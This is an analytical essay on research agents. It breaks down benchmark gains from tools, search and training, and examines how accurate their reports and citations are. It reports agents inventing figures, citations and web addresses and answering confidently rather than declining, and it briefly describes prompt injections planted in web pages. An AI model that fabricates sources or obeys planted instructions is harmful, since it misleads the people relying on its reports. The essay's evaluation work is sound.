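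In *Agentic Reasoning*, Wu, Zhu and Liu (2025) at Oxford found larger gains on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They combined a reasoning model with a search agent, a coding agent and a "Mind Map", which stores the steps of the argument as a network the model can query. The closest baseline in their results, the open reasoning model QwQ-32B, scored 75.6 percent in physics, 39.8 in chemistry and 68.4 in biology without tools. Their system scored 88.1, 58.3 and 79.6. Some of the gain may come from the other language models it uses, since a separate one writes the code.

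Their comparison also shows that the benefit of a tool depends heavily on how it is connected to the model. When QwQ-32B received retrieved text in the standard way, its physics score rose by about one point and its chemistry score fell by about one. When the model could search while reasoning, it gained 2 points in physics and 7 in chemistry.

Wu and colleagues found that web search and coding were enough for most tasks, and that adding other tools could make the results worse because the model sometimes chose the wrong one. X-Master, with two web tools, beat a system with more than 500 specialist tools on a set of biology questions.

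Hugging Face built an open version of deep research in 24 hours. Running on o1, it answered 55.15 percent of the questions on GAIA, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's powerful 'Deep Research' upgrade got an open source replica*. The article contrasts OpenAI's score of 67.36 percent with 9.7 percent for GPT-4 Turbo without an agent. Because o1 is a much stronger model than GPT-4 Turbo, the 9.7 percent is not a baseline for Hugging Face's system.

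The 12-point gap between Hugging Face's system and OpenAI's reflects every difference between them. OpenAI used a newer model, trained it to browse and had far longer to work on its system.

OpenAI's lead over the previous best system on GAIA was much smaller. That system scored 63.64 percent, or 105 of the 165 public questions, while deep research averaged about 111. OpenAI's table doesn't name the system's model or scaffold, but the model was presumably released before o3. If so, someone had come within about six questions of deep research by building a good agent around an older model.

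But the two scores may not be comparable. Hugging Face called its own 55 percent the best single-attempt result submitted, which implies that the system with 63.64 percent combined several attempts. If so, Deep research led by about 12 points on single attempts. When it combined 64 attempts, it scored 72.57 percent, about 9 points above the earlier system's 63.64 percent.

Scaffolds were still competitive a year later. *InternAgent-1.5* (2026) describes a framework for scientific research. On GAIA, the framework outperformed two open agents trained for such tasks, Tongyi DeepResearch (70.9 percent) and MiroThinker (80.8 percent). On a separate test of scientific research, it scored 37.7 percent using Gemini 3 Pro and o4-mini, while Gemini 3 Pro alone scored 18.5 percent.

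By 2026, though, "untrained" meant something different than it had for DeepSeek-R1, because a scaffold built around a leading general model benefits from any tool-use training the developer gave the model.

### BrowseComp and the questions it left out

On BrowseComp, training in the use of tools seems to matter more than access to them. According to press reports of OpenAI's results, GPT-4o scored near zero even with browsing, o1 reached about 10 percent without it, and deep research answered about half of the questions (51.5 percent, according to Zeng and colleagues). If access to the web were enough, GPT-4o should have done better than o1, which had no access.

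OpenAI kept only questions that GPT-4o failed, as Allabadi and colleagues describe, which exaggerates the contrast. Suppose the writers draft 100 questions and GPT-4o can answer 20, the same 20 every time. They throw those out, and GPT-4o scores zero on the remaining 80. Another model might also be able to answer 20 of the original 100, only four of which were thrown out. It would score 16 out of 80, or 20 percent, despite being no more capable than GPT-4o.

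The questions were also screened against o1, which still scored about 10 percent. Its answers probably vary between attempts, so it can fail a question once and solve it later. GPT-4o was used in the same screening, so comparing it with o1 is fairer than comparing either with a model that wasn't. That comparison suggests that reasoning without a browser helped more on these questions than browsing without much reasoning.

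An early version of deep research also had to fail each question for it to be included, so the screening should have lowered the released agent's score as well. That makes its 51.5 percent more impressive. But the score reflects the combined effect of o3, the browser, the training and a long running time, which OpenAI didn't vary separately. Scores have since risen, and a single Claude Opus 4.6 agent reached about 84 percent in early 2026.

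### Changing one part at a time

BrowseComp-Plus comes closer to separating the causes. Chen and colleagues took BrowseComp's questions and replaced the live web with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents. They had o3 look for pages that supported each known answer, and student annotators spent more than 400 hours checking them. They kept 830 of the original 1,266 questions. For each one, they also added an average of about 76 pages that look relevant but don't help.

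Every agent searches the same collection of documents, and the researchers can change the search tool without changing anything else. The basic tool, BM25, is a long-established method that ranks documents by the words they share with the query. The better one, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, uses a language model to match documents to the query by meaning. Each search returns the openings of five documents.

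In the 2026 version of the paper, Chen and colleagues added scores without any search:

| Model | No search (%) | Basic search (%) | Better search (%) | Searches per question, better search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.2 | 55.9 | 70.1 | 21.7 |
| o3 | 19.5 | 49.3 | 63.5 | 24.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, high effort | 3.1 | 28.7 | 42.9 | 18.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.4 | 15.5 | 36.1 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9 | 14.6 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
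| Qwen3-32B | 1.0 | 3.5 | 10.4 | 0.9 |
| Search-R1-32B | 0.5 | 3.9 | 10.4 | 1.7 |

With the same basic search tool and documents, Search-R1 scores 3.9 percent and GPT-5 scores 55.9 percent, so the 52-point difference must come from the models. About half of that difference, 25.7 points, is present even when neither model can search. Chen and colleagues suspect that o3 and GPT-5 may have seen BrowseComp in training, so some of those points could come from memorised answers.

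With a better search tool, GPT-5 gains 14.2 points and Claude Opus 4 more than doubles its score. Most of the commercial models also need fewer searches. A better tool can therefore improve results a lot without any change to the model, as people who attribute the gains to tools would expect. But GPT-5 with the basic tool still beats every non-OpenAI model with the better one.

When given all the supporting documents, GPT-4.1 answered 93.5 percent of the questions, compared with 35.4 percent when it had to search. Qwen3-32B rose from 10.4 to 83.3 percent. Both models could already work out the answer from the evidence, but they couldn't find the evidence. Receiving the right pages also spares a model from sorting through misleading ones, which is part of the task.

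This result supports both sides. The models had much more ability than their scores showed, but a search tool alone let them use only some of it because they weren't good enough at searching.

Search-R1 is an agent built from a Qwen model and trained with reinforcement learning to search. With the better tool, it gets the same score as Qwen3-32B, though the comparison is rough because the two have different starting models. Search-R1's training clearly didn't teach it to keep searching, since it searches fewer than two times per question.

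*CAFE* offers a better test because it keeps the starting model the same. Before any extra training, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, gave exactly the right answer to 4.4 percent of the BrowseComp-Plus questions. Training on worked examples raised that to 5.3 percent, and adding GRPO raised it to 6.8 percent. Replacing GRPO with the paper's own method, which gives the model feedback on the course of each attempt, brought the score to 7.7 percent. From the untrained starting point to this last version, the number of correct answers rose from about 37 to 64.

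Another small agent improved by a similar amount on Humanity's Last Exam. *MARS* (2025) trains a model in two roles, one that reads and condenses pages and one that reasons. The trained model scored 7.38 percent, roughly double its base model's score and a gain of 3.86 points. DeepSeek-R1-0528, a larger model, scored 17.7 percent on the exam's text questions without tools, more than twice as much. Training can greatly improve a small model's research ability and still leave it far behind a larger model.

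GPT-4.1's score rose from 35.4 to 43.6 percent when Chen and colleagues gave it a page reader, which let it open whole documents instead of seeing only the first 512 tokens. Qwen3-32B gained 1.3 points from the same tool. GPT-4.1 used the tool nearly twice per question, while Qwen3-32B used it about once every four questions.

### More searches and more attempts

GPT-5 learned different things in training than Qwen3-32B, but it also runs more than 20 times as many searches. To measure how much the extra searches help, researchers have to vary the number of searches while keeping the model the same.

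Chen and colleagues tested gpt-oss, a pair of open models from OpenAI with low, medium and high reasoning effort settings. With the better search tool, the smaller model, gpt-oss-20B, scored 13.4 percent at low effort and 34.6 percent at high effort, as its searches rose from about 2 per question to 24. At high effort it also beat the larger model at low effort, which scored 24.9 percent. Most of the smaller model's improvement came between low and medium effort, where its score rose 16.5 points with about 12 more searches per question. Going from medium to high added 4.7 points with about 10 more searches.

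The setting changes both how long the model reasons and how often it searches. To focus on searching, Zeng and colleagues told agents to keep looking each time they gave an answer, and allowed them more tool calls. On 100 BrowseComp questions, this raised the open model GLM-4.5's score from 19 to 27 percent and Qwen3-2507's from 8 to 18 percent. Pushing the agents further eventually lowered their scores. The researchers think the models lose track of what they are doing when a single run becomes very long.

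A scaffold can therefore supply some of the persistence a model lacks, but it can't keep a long search coherent. GLM-4.5's improvement is only eight questions out of 100, and could easily be a few questions larger or smaller on another sample.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, which covers nine tests of coding, web navigation, science and customer service, found that higher reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most of its comparisons. The large gains from extra reasoning on BrowseComp-Plus may therefore be specific to questions that are hard mainly because they require persistent searching.

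Running several attempts at once avoids the problem of very long runs. Taking the consensus of 64 attempts raised the GAIA score of OpenAI's deep research by 5.2 points, more than the lead a single attempt had over the previous record. Scores rose most on the hardest questions, from 47.6 to 58.0 percent, and by about 4 points on each of the other two levels.

GLM-4.5 answered 16 percent of the BrowseComp questions correctly in one attempt, and 67 percent correctly at least once in 32 attempts. But it couldn't identify which attempt was right, and taking the most common answer was correct for only about 41 percent of questions.

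Zeng and colleagues then used the same model as a verifier that searches for evidence about each proposed answer. On BrowseComp, GLM-4.5 needed about 75 tool calls to find an answer but only 18 to check one. Raising its accuracy from 30 to 40 percent took roughly 500 extra tool calls when the researchers only added attempts, but about 100 when they added a verifier.

Using these methods together, GLM-4.5 reached 54 percent on the sample, about the same as OpenAI's deep research on the full test. So a general open model with enough computation could match a specialised product from the previous year. Tongyi DeepResearch, which Alibaba had trained for this kind of search, rose from 43.4 to 69 percent with similar extra computation. It was about 16 points ahead of GLM-4.5 before the extra computation and 15 ahead after it. The models differ in other ways, but a similar gap is what one would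 expect if the gains from training and computation add together.

Anthropic's multi-agent system also uses more tokens, nearly four times as many as one of the company's ordinary agents. Anthropic's engineers attribute most of the improvement to the extra tokens, but some of it may come from dividing the work among subagents. To separate the two effects, Anthropic would have to compare the system with a single agent that runs several times and uses the same total number of tokens.

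### How the gain divides

How much of the gain comes from access to tools and how much from training in their use depends on the test. On Humanity's Last Exam, the model itself matters most. Search and code execution added 3.4 points to the score of DeepSeek-R1-0528, which had not been trained to use them, and 4.6 points to that of o3, which had. The two models took different sets of questions, but the similar gains suggest that training in tool use contributed little on this exam in 2025. Repeated attempts contributed more, at least for X-Masters.

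BrowseComp depends far more on search. GPT-4.1 without search scored 3.9 percent on the fixed version, and GPT-5 with the better tool scored 70.1, a rise of 66.3 points. There are two ways to split it:

- Add search first, and GPT-4.1 gains 31.6 points. Replacing it with GPT-5 adds another 34.7.
- Replace the model first, and the score rises by 22.3 points. Search then adds 43.9.

Search therefore accounts for 48 to 66 percent of the rise, depending on whether search or the newer model is added first. Search raised GPT-5's score by 12.4 points more than it raised GPT-4.1's, and that extra gain requires both the tool and a model that can use it well. If GPT-5 had memorised some of the answers, search helped it by even more than the measured gain.

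The model's contribution is harder to break down because GPT-5 is stronger than GPT-4.1, reasons for longer, searches two and a half times as often and was trained differently. The results for gpt-oss suggest that the amount of work explains much of the difference, since changing one setting shifted the smaller model's score by 21 points. But Qwen3-2507 stopped early even when allowed to continue, so a model may need training before it will use a larger budget.

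An experiment could settle most of this by comparing three versions of one base model: one with no further reinforcement learning, one trained on reasoning problems without tools, and one trained for equally long on browsing tasks. Each version would take the same test with no search, basic search and better search, and with three token limits. The scaffold would push every version to use its full token budget, so that none did badly just because it stopped early. The questions would be new, and their writers would not screen them against any of the models in the experiment.

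Running all 27 combinations on 830 questions each would take 22,410 runs. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* ran about that many for roughly $40,000, though long searches could cost much more. Training would be a separate, larger expense, but a company that builds research agents may already have suitable versions of its models.

If tools mainly let a model use abilities it already has, the first version should come close to the third once both have good search and the same budget. If training in browsing is what matters, the third should stay well ahead at every budget. If reasoning is the main cause, the second should do nearly as well as the third, despite having no practice with a browser.

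## How accurate the reports and citations are

The exam and search tests ask for short answers, which a grader can compare with a key. A report makes dozens or hundreds of statements, most of them linked to sources, and nobody has a key for it. It can fail in at least five ways, some much easier for a reader to notice than others:

- A false statement. In the sample report that Benedict Evans checked, the iPhone had 69 percent of the Japanese market, while one of the two cited sources gave 36 percent.
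- A source that does not exist. A New York lawyer was punished in 2023 for a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had made up, a case recalled by Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*.
- A source that does not support the sentence. Claude Opus 4.6, working on a problem about delivery riders in India, cited two programming questions from the site Stack Overflow and a Chinese datasheet for an electronic component. The example comes from Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026), in *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*.
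- An important omission. When FutureSearch (2025) tested commercial research tools, Claude apparently could not read PDFs, so it missed anything published only in that format.
- Confidence that does not match accuracy. In a test of bias, OpenAI included questions that did not contain enough information for an answer. Deep research correctly chose "unknown" 63 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent for o1.

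### What OpenAI reported in 2025

On PersonQA, the test of facts about people, deep research answered 86 percent of questions correctly, compared with 55 percent for o1 without a browser. OpenAI reported that deep research hallucinated, or made something up, 13 percent of the time and o1 20 percent. It found that the 13 percent figure overstated deep research's hallucinations because some of the test's answers were out of date. For example, the agent might correctly list more of a well-known person's children than the answer key did.

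The same figures also suggest that deep research is bad at declining to answer. If both percentages are shares of all the questions, it gave a right or an invented answer 99 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for o1. Its answers were more reliable, since about 13 percent of them were wrong, compared with 27 percent of o1's. But it invented an answer for 13 of every 14 questions it failed to get right, while o1 did so for 20 of every 45. The outdated key exaggerates this contrast somewhat.

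At launch, OpenAI had expected the agent's trouble with conveying uncertainty, and with telling rumours from authoritative information, to improve quickly.

FutureSearch saw similar behaviour in mid-2025. A reader of its results said that a tool that finds 70 percent of the numbers and leaves the rest blank is quite good, but one that fills the gaps with plausible made-up numbers is worse than useless. FutureSearch had no exact count, but one of its researchers guessed from looking through the runs that 70 to 80 percent of the failures on such tasks were wrong assertions rather than refusals to answer.

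Browsing therefore reduced the errors a model makes when it has to recall a fact it never properly learned. It did much less to improve how well the agent judged when to rely on a source or when to report that it had no answer.

### How graders score a long report

*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) has 100 research tasks in 22 fields, half in Chinese and half in English. The researchers based the mix of fields on about 44,000 real requests to a chatbot with web search, and experienced specialists wrote the tasks. FutureSearch's benchmark with almost the same name is a different test.

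They score each report in two ways. For overall quality, a language model acts as the judge. It first writes a rubric for the task, with criteria under four headings: how comprehensive the report is, how deep its analysis goes, how well it follows the instructions, and how readable it is. The judge also decides how much weight each criterion should have. It then awards points to the report and to a reference report on the same task, and software combines them:

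quality score = 100 × report's points / (report's points + reference's points)

A score of 50 means the report is as good as the reference. Du and colleagues added the reference because judges that saw one report at a time gave nearly everything high scores. But the references came from Google's own Deep Research in April 2025, and the judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google's agent came first with 48.9, which mostly means its reports were about as good as its earlier ones. A judge may also give higher scores to text from its own family of models.

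To check the judge, more than 70 people with relevant expertise graded reports on the 50 Chinese tasks. Du and colleagues found that their scores correlated strongly with the judge's. This supports the ranking, but it doesn't show that the reports were true. The judge compares two texts without looking anything up, so a well-organised report with wrong numbers can score well.

The second method checks citations. A model extracts each statement that has a link, removes duplicates, fetches the page and decides whether the page supports the statement. Citation accuracy is the share of statement-link pairs in which the page supports the statement. The table below gives results for the four research agents and two of the ordinary models with web search.

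| System, 2025 | Quality score | Citation accuracy (%) | Supported citations per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 48.9 | 81.4 | 111.2 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 47.0 | 78.0 | 40.8 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 42.3 | 90.2 | 31.3 |
| Grok Deeper Search | 40.2 | 83.6 | 8.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 40.7 | 93.7 | 32.5 |
| Perplexity Sonar Reasoning Pro | 40.2 | 39.4 | 8.4 |

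The two agents with the best reports had the least accurate citations of the four. Dividing the number of supported citations by the accuracy gives an estimate of the total, which implies roughly 25 unsupported citations in a typical Gemini report, 12 in one from OpenAI and 3 in one from Perplexity. Gemini's reports also contained far more supported citations than any other system's, so they may still be the most useful to someone willing to check the citations.

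A report can also score well on citation accuracy by citing very little, because the measure ignores statements without a link. Citation recall accounts for them by measuring what share of the statements that need a source have enough support from the sources cited. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), Hirsch, Wan and colleagues tested AI-Q, an open research system from Nvidia, on the English tasks. Its citation precision, a measure close to citation accuracy, was 87.6 percent, but its citation recall was 64.5 percent. A reader who checked only the links would find that most held up, and could miss that about a third of the statements that needed support did not have enough.

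### Links to pages that never existed

Rao and colleagues checked whether the cited web addresses work. They used software to request every address in the reports that Google's and OpenAI's agents had written for the tasks by Du and colleagues. If an address failed, the software looked for a saved copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. A saved copy meant that the page had once existed. If there was none, they classed the address as hallucinated.

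By this measure, 13.3 percent of the addresses from Google's agent were hallucinated and another 5.2 percent were dead links to pages that had once existed. For OpenAI's agent, the figures were 3.5 and 6.6 percent. Google's agent gave about 113 addresses per report and OpenAI's about 41, so Google's gave roughly 15 hallucinated addresses per report and OpenAI's one or two.

Rao and colleagues conclude that research agents make up web addresses more often than ordinary models with search, 10.7 percent of the time compared with 4.8 percent. But almost three-quarters of the agents' addresses came from Google's agent, so the average mostly reflects that one agent. OpenAI's agent made up addresses less often than six of the eight ordinary models. The researchers describe their figures as lower bounds, partly because they excluded pages that blocked their software. But the figures could also be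 too high, because the method counts a real page as hallucinated if it has disappeared and the archive never saved it.

This failure is easy to fix. Rao and colleagues wrote an 83-line link checker and let three models use it while answering 435 questions from specialists. Before that, between 5 and 16 percent of the models' links were dead. Afterwards, fewer than 2 percent were dead or hallucinated on any of the paper's counts. The checker could not classify up to a fifth of the links, but most of a sample of those worked in a real browser. Like search, the checker helps only models that are good enough to use it. The smaller model GPT-5-nano also had it, but kept proposing addresses that the checker had already flagged, in some cases for 14 rounds.

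A link checker would have passed the Stack Overflow pages cited in the report on delivery riders, because the pages exist. Someone still has to read each page to check whether it supports the sentence that cites it.

### How well experts and software can check

A correct citation doesn't make a statement true, since the source may be outdated or disputed. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) therefore asked specialists to judge statements from research reports against the wider scientific literature.

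The study recruited PhD-level specialists and had each propose six questions in a field where they had published. Research agents wrote the reports, and the specialists picked the three they felt most confident about. The researchers running the study then hid test items among the statements. Some were real sentences altered to introduce an error, for example by reversing cause and effect, dropping a qualification or crediting a finding to the wrong source. Others were narrow statements that the researchers had confirmed.

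Working alone, the specialists judged only 60.8 percent of the hidden items correctly. Of the 143 items, 120 contained a planted error, so someone who rejected everything would have scored 84 percent. Only 23 items were true, so at least 33 of the specialists' 56 mistakes were planted errors they accepted, even though the items were in their own fields and they knew there were hidden tests.

The specialists did much better in the next round, when a checking agent gave its own verdict and evidence wherever it disagreed with them, and they decided whether to change their verdicts. The agent led them to correct 22.4 percent of the items and misled them on 2.8 percent, which raised their accuracy to about 80 percent. After two more rounds with stronger agents, their accuracy reached 90.9 percent. Part of this improvement may have come from reviewing disputed items again rather than from the agents'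 help.

Of the statements the researchers had not tampered with, 27 percent were unsupported. The rate for an average sentence would be lower, because Huang and colleagues deliberately sampled important and risky statements, though these are also the ones a reader is most likely to act on.

Software can do some of the checking. Older fact-checkers, which compare a statement with short passages from search results, were right 52 to 59 percent of the time. GPT-Researcher, a general research agent, reached 69 percent when used as a checker. It accepted almost every true statement, but a third of what it accepted was unsupported. DeepFact-Eval, which Huang and colleagues built to read whole documents and ask detailed questions about them, reached 83 percent with GPT-4.1 and 87 percent with GPT-5. Versions of DeepFact-Eval helped revise the labels used to score it, so its scores may be too high.

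These results also limit what the other tests can show, since most of them rely on a model to decide whether a source supports a sentence. A difference of a few points in citation accuracy between two systems could easily come from the judging model.

### Where the errors enter

An agent can make mistakes while gathering pages, reading them, combining what it has read or writing the report. Yu, Tang and colleagues (*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, 2026) and Hirsch and colleagues went through the logs of several systems to find out at which of these stages the mistakes happened.

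Failures in gathering information mostly lead to omissions. Yu and colleagues ran MiroThinker, an open research model, on 100 BrowseComp questions. Websites blocked it on 392 of its 4,666 steps, about one in twelve. In 47 of the 100 runs, it also sent searches that were too vague or badly aimed. On several of the tests, GPT-5-mini often stopped before it had enough evidence.

Reading a single page is the most reliable step. Hirsch and colleagues examined the three top-ranked open systems on the benchmark by Du and colleagues. AI-Q made mistakes in 3.8 percent of the passages it copied from single documents, usually by leaving out necessary context. MS-Agent, from ModelScope, made mistakes in 0.9 percent of its summaries of single documents. TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, did so in 14.9 percent.

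A page can also contain instructions meant for the agent, for instance to recommend a certain product. OpenAI tested such attacks on deep research before launch. In the text-only tests, the attacks worked up to 4 percent of the time on a version without the final safety measures and almost never on the released version.

Accuracy drops sharply when agents combine pages. AI-Q's summaries of all the pages returned by a search had mistakes in 62 percent of the sentences sampled, and the notes its research agents wrote from those summaries had mistakes in 71 percent. Hirsch and colleagues compare the process to a game of telephone, because each agent rewrites what the last one passed on, and facts get separated from their citations. Their definition of a mistake is broad, though, and includes true sentences that have lost one of the citations they need.

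They then traced the errors in the finished reports to the agents where they began. The orchestrator, the agent that assembles the final report, accounted for 84.7 percent of the errors in AI-Q, 52.6 percent in MS-Agent and 100 percent in TrajectoryKit. AI-Q's research agents made mistakes in 71 percent of their sentences but accounted for only 15 percent of the final errors, partly because many of their notes never reach the report. The tracing method also starts from the finished report and stops at the first agent where it finds a mistake. If a research agent invents a fact and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the method attributes the error only to the orchestrator.

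The systems made different kinds of errors. Nearly 70 percent of AI-Q's final errors were citation problems, and the rest were hallucinations. MS-Agent sometimes cited the numbers of its own internal notes, which are useless to a reader. In TrajectoryKit, 95 percent of the errors were hallucinations, often an exact statistic attached to a source that did not contain it.

Yu and colleagues used GPT-5 to check 100 reports from each of two systems for broader faults. The first system ran on GPT-5, and 51 of its reports strayed from the user's request, while 25 contained claims that their sources did not support. The second, Step Deep Research, ran on the smaller model Step-3.5-Flash. It seldom strayed, but 80 of its reports contained unsupported claims, apparently because it filled in required sections even when it had found nothing to put in them. Only 44 reports from the first system and 13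 from the second had no serious fault. GPT-5 may have graded the first system's reports more leniently because GPT-5 also wrote them.

Simple changes can reduce some of these errors. Hirsch and colleagues told AI-Q's orchestrator not to use information without a citation, and in a separate trial gave it the original passages instead of the research notes. Each change raised citation recall by about 5 points, and using the original passages also raised precision from 87.6 to 94.1 percent. Report quality stayed the same. The gains in recall are only slightly larger than the margin of error on each score, but they are plausible because both changes keep the writer closer to its sources.

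### Professional work

Asthana and colleagues tested whether agents could do the work of a management consultant. They gave 70 tasks to three systems: OpenAI's o3-deep-research, Google's deep research agent on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Claude Opus 4.6 with web search. Each task came with two to four files, many of which contained deliberate traps, such as a footnote that contradicted the main text or two tables that used different units.

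Former consultants graded every response against about 15 yes-or-no checks for the task, such as whether a particular figure was right. They also gave it 0 to 3 points for each of five qualities: accurate data, sound analysis, relevance, correct execution and usable format. A response was acceptable if it passed at least 80 percent of the checks, averaged at least 2.5 points and had no zeros.

| System | Accepted (%) | Checks passed (%) | Average points (0–3) | Responses with a zero (%) |
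|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-deep-research | 15.7 | 60.2 | 1.89 | 10.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro deep research | 12.9 | 58.2 | 1.68 | 30.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with search | 12.9 | 48.6 | 1.55 | 41.4 |

The acceptance rates are 11, 9 and 9 responses out of 70, which are too close to rank the systems. On 45 of the tasks, no system produced an acceptable response. The other columns show how they failed. Claude scored zero for data accuracy on 22 tasks, often because it had failed to read the files and made up figures instead. OpenAI's agent rarely failed completely, but a mistake early in its calculations often made everything after it wrong. In one task, about freight costs at a packaging company, about €4.5 billion of investment could have been based on a single wrong revenue figure.

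A model sorted the graders' comments by type of failure and found fabricated data in 81 of the 210 responses and a missing section in 57. These counts are rough, since a simpler program often sorted the same comments differently.

Some responses failed the test for reasons that had little to do with research, such as a crash in the agent's code for producing a Word document. Results also varied between runs. OpenAI's agent failed to read the files on 20 tasks in an earlier run and on 3 in the final run. All the graded responses came from agents, so there is no acceptance rate for human consultants to compare with theirs.

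OpenAI ran its own test of the agent on expert-level tasks before the launch in 2025. Specialists judged that the agent had automated several hours of difficult investigation, but the pass rates in the company's charts appear to be about 15 to 25 percent. A task's estimated economic value predicted whether the agent would pass better than the number of hours a person would need. OpenAI interpreted this as a sign that different things are difficult for models and for people. The launch page doesn't explain what counted as a pass, so the similarity to the consulting results may be a coincidence.

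An expert may still be able to fix a failed report faster than they could write their own, as Evans conceded, but that depends on how long it takes to check the report.

### What checking costs

None of these tests timed people doing the same work with and without an agent, but some recorded how long it took to check an agent's output. In Hirsch and colleagues' study, trained graduate students needed about 10 minutes to judge a single sentence against the material the agent had used. Experts in Huang and colleagues' study spent more than 400 hours on 944 statements, or about 25 minutes per statement across all rounds.

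Suppose an analyst could write a report alone in 8 hours. An agent delivers one with 60 cited statements, and the analyst spends half an hour on the request and a first reading. If 78 percent of the citations hold up, as they did for OpenAI's agent in 2025, about 13 don't. Say each of those takes 10 minutes to repair, a little over 2 hours in total. That leaves about 5 hours and 20 minutes for checking before the agent stops saving time, which is just over 5 minutes per statement:

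- At 2 minutes per statement, checking takes 2 hours. The whole job takes 4 hours and 40 minutes, and the agent saves 3 hours and 20 minutes.
- At 10 minutes per statement, checking takes 10 hours. The whole job takes 12 hours and 40 minutes, so the analyst would have finished sooner alone.

A reader can realistically check a number in a table on the linked page in two minutes, but not a claim that summarises three scientific papers. The agent therefore saves the most time when it collects simple facts, and may save none on the expert synthesis that OpenAI advertised.

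The analyst could also check a random sample of 15 of the 60 statements. With 13 bad citations in the report, the chance of missing all of them is under 2 percent, so a sample is a good way to find out whether a report has a problem. But it would typically find only three of the 13. If the reader knows which statements a decision depends on, checking those makes more sense than checking a random sample.

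DeepFact-Eval, an automatic checker, cost $1.16 per statement with GPT-4.1, or about $70 for this report. A version that checks related statements in groups of ten cost $0.21 per statement and was right 76 percent of the time. Neither is accurate enough to replace the analyst, but Huang and colleagues found that specialists do better when they review a checker's evidence than when they start from scratch, so the software could reduce both errors and the analyst's time.

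### Human mistakes and newer systems

People make mistakes too, which is one reply to sceptics who say that a report with this many errors can't count as expert work. The specialists in the study by Huang and colleagues overlooked dozens of planted errors, and the paper cites earlier work that found mistakes in human-written literature reviews. If a company would otherwise give the job to a tired junior analyst, a citation accuracy of 80 or 90 percent may be no worse than what it already gets.

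The evidence for this reply is thin, because none of these tests scored human reports by the same method. FutureSearch's test comes closest, and in it the best commercial tool of mid-2025 was "still clearly worse than a skilled human". Skilled people with plenty of time had also worked out the correct answers, so the standard was higher than ordinary office work. The best tool was o3 with ordinary web search, which did better than OpenAI's slower deep research. FutureSearch thinks one reason was that o3 tended to go back and check its own findings.

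An accuracy figure also doesn't measure how easily a reader can find the errors. An analyst can usually say which numbers they were unsure of and where they found them, but an agent presents an invented figure in the same confident tone as the rest, which gives the reader little help in deciding which figures to check.

Newer systems score higher for report quality on the benchmark by Du and colleagues. The best agent of 2025 scored 48.9. In 2026, AI-Q scored 52.6 on the English tasks, and the GPT-5 system tested by Yu and colleagues scored 53.6 on the full set. Measured in the judge's points, the best result rose from about 4 percent below the reference reports to about 16 percent above them.

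Citations show no such clear gain. AI-Q's precision of 87.6 percent falls within the range of the four agents from 2025, and its developers could apparently have raised it above 90 with a small change. Yu and colleagues give their two systems citation scores of 0.47 and 0.41. If those are citation accuracies, they are far below those of all four earlier agents. The newer systems are open, though, and the earlier agents were commercial products, so the comparison doesn't show whether Google's or OpenAI's citations have improved.

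The consulting test doesn't show steady progress either. OpenAI's o3-deep-research, built on a model from 2025, did at least as well as two systems whose models came out in February 2026. Files that Claude didn't read lowered its score considerably. Both newer models have since been replaced.

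## What gains from tools imply for the speed of AI progress

Even if an agent's reports need checking, the agent could be a sign that AI is advancing faster than forecasters expect. In the numbered argument above, the agents' high scores are the reason to expect highly capable AI at an earlier date. To test that argument, a forecaster first has to know how much ordinary progress a gain from tools is equivalent to. One method converts the gain into training compute, and another into months.

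### Compute-equivalent gain

Tom Davidson and three co-authors proposed the conversion into compute in the 2023 paper from Epoch AI on improvements made after training. The compute-equivalent gain is how many times more training compute an unimproved model would need to match the improved one. The calculation has three steps:

1. Test a model, trained with an amount of compute C, without the addition.
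2. Test the same model with the addition.
3. Estimate C′, the compute that a model without the addition would need to reach the higher score.

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

If a model with a browser matches one without a browser that took five times as much compute to train, the gain is 5.

Epoch AI ran no experiments of its own. It looked through other researchers' papers for cases in which a small model with an addition beat a larger model without it, so most of its estimates are lower bounds. The main ones for tools and agents are:

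| Addition | Test | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Toolformer, a small model trained to use a search engine, a calculator and other tools | Facts, mathematics and dates | More than 20 |
| Toolformer | General question answering | More than 7 |
| Toolformer | Translation | About 1 (no gain) |
| WebGPT, with eight times as many examples of people browsing | Long answers to everyday questions | About 13 |
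| WebGPT, choosing the best of several answers | TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers | More than 220 |
| LATS, an agent that explores and evaluates several lines of attack | Short programming problems | More than 10 |

The extra training took little compute. Toolformer's took about 0.1 percent as much as the model's original training, and WebGPT's about 0.01 percent. LATS needed no extra training, but it used roughly 80 times as much computation for each programming problem.

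These numbers seem to support the idea that cheap tools bring out a lot of existing ability, but they don't all measure the same thing. The estimate of 13 comes from WebGPT models that all had a browser but had learned from different numbers of human demonstrations, so it is evidence about training in tool use. The figure of 220 combines the effects of the browser, the training and choosing among several answers.

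A very high compute-equivalent gain can also mean that larger models barely improve on a test, so any other improvement looks equivalent to a huge increase in compute. Epoch AI got a gain of 1.2 million when it fitted a simple curve to one mathematics test, and it considered that figure implausible. It also doubts that the gains from separate additions multiply. Multiplying Toolformer's 20 by the 9 Epoch AI found for step-by-step reasoning would give 180, and a few more additions would make a small model appear to match one trained with more compute than anyone has.

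A follow-up, *Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements*, tried to project such gains but concluded that there was too little data. It listed the metric and an ill-defined "average task" among the weaknesses of its analysis.

OpenAI's figures for o3 allow a rough estimate for a more recent model. Epoch AI sometimes assumes that each multiplication of compute adds the same number of points. If k times as much compute adds G points and a tool adds g points, then:

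compute-equivalent gain = k^(g/G)

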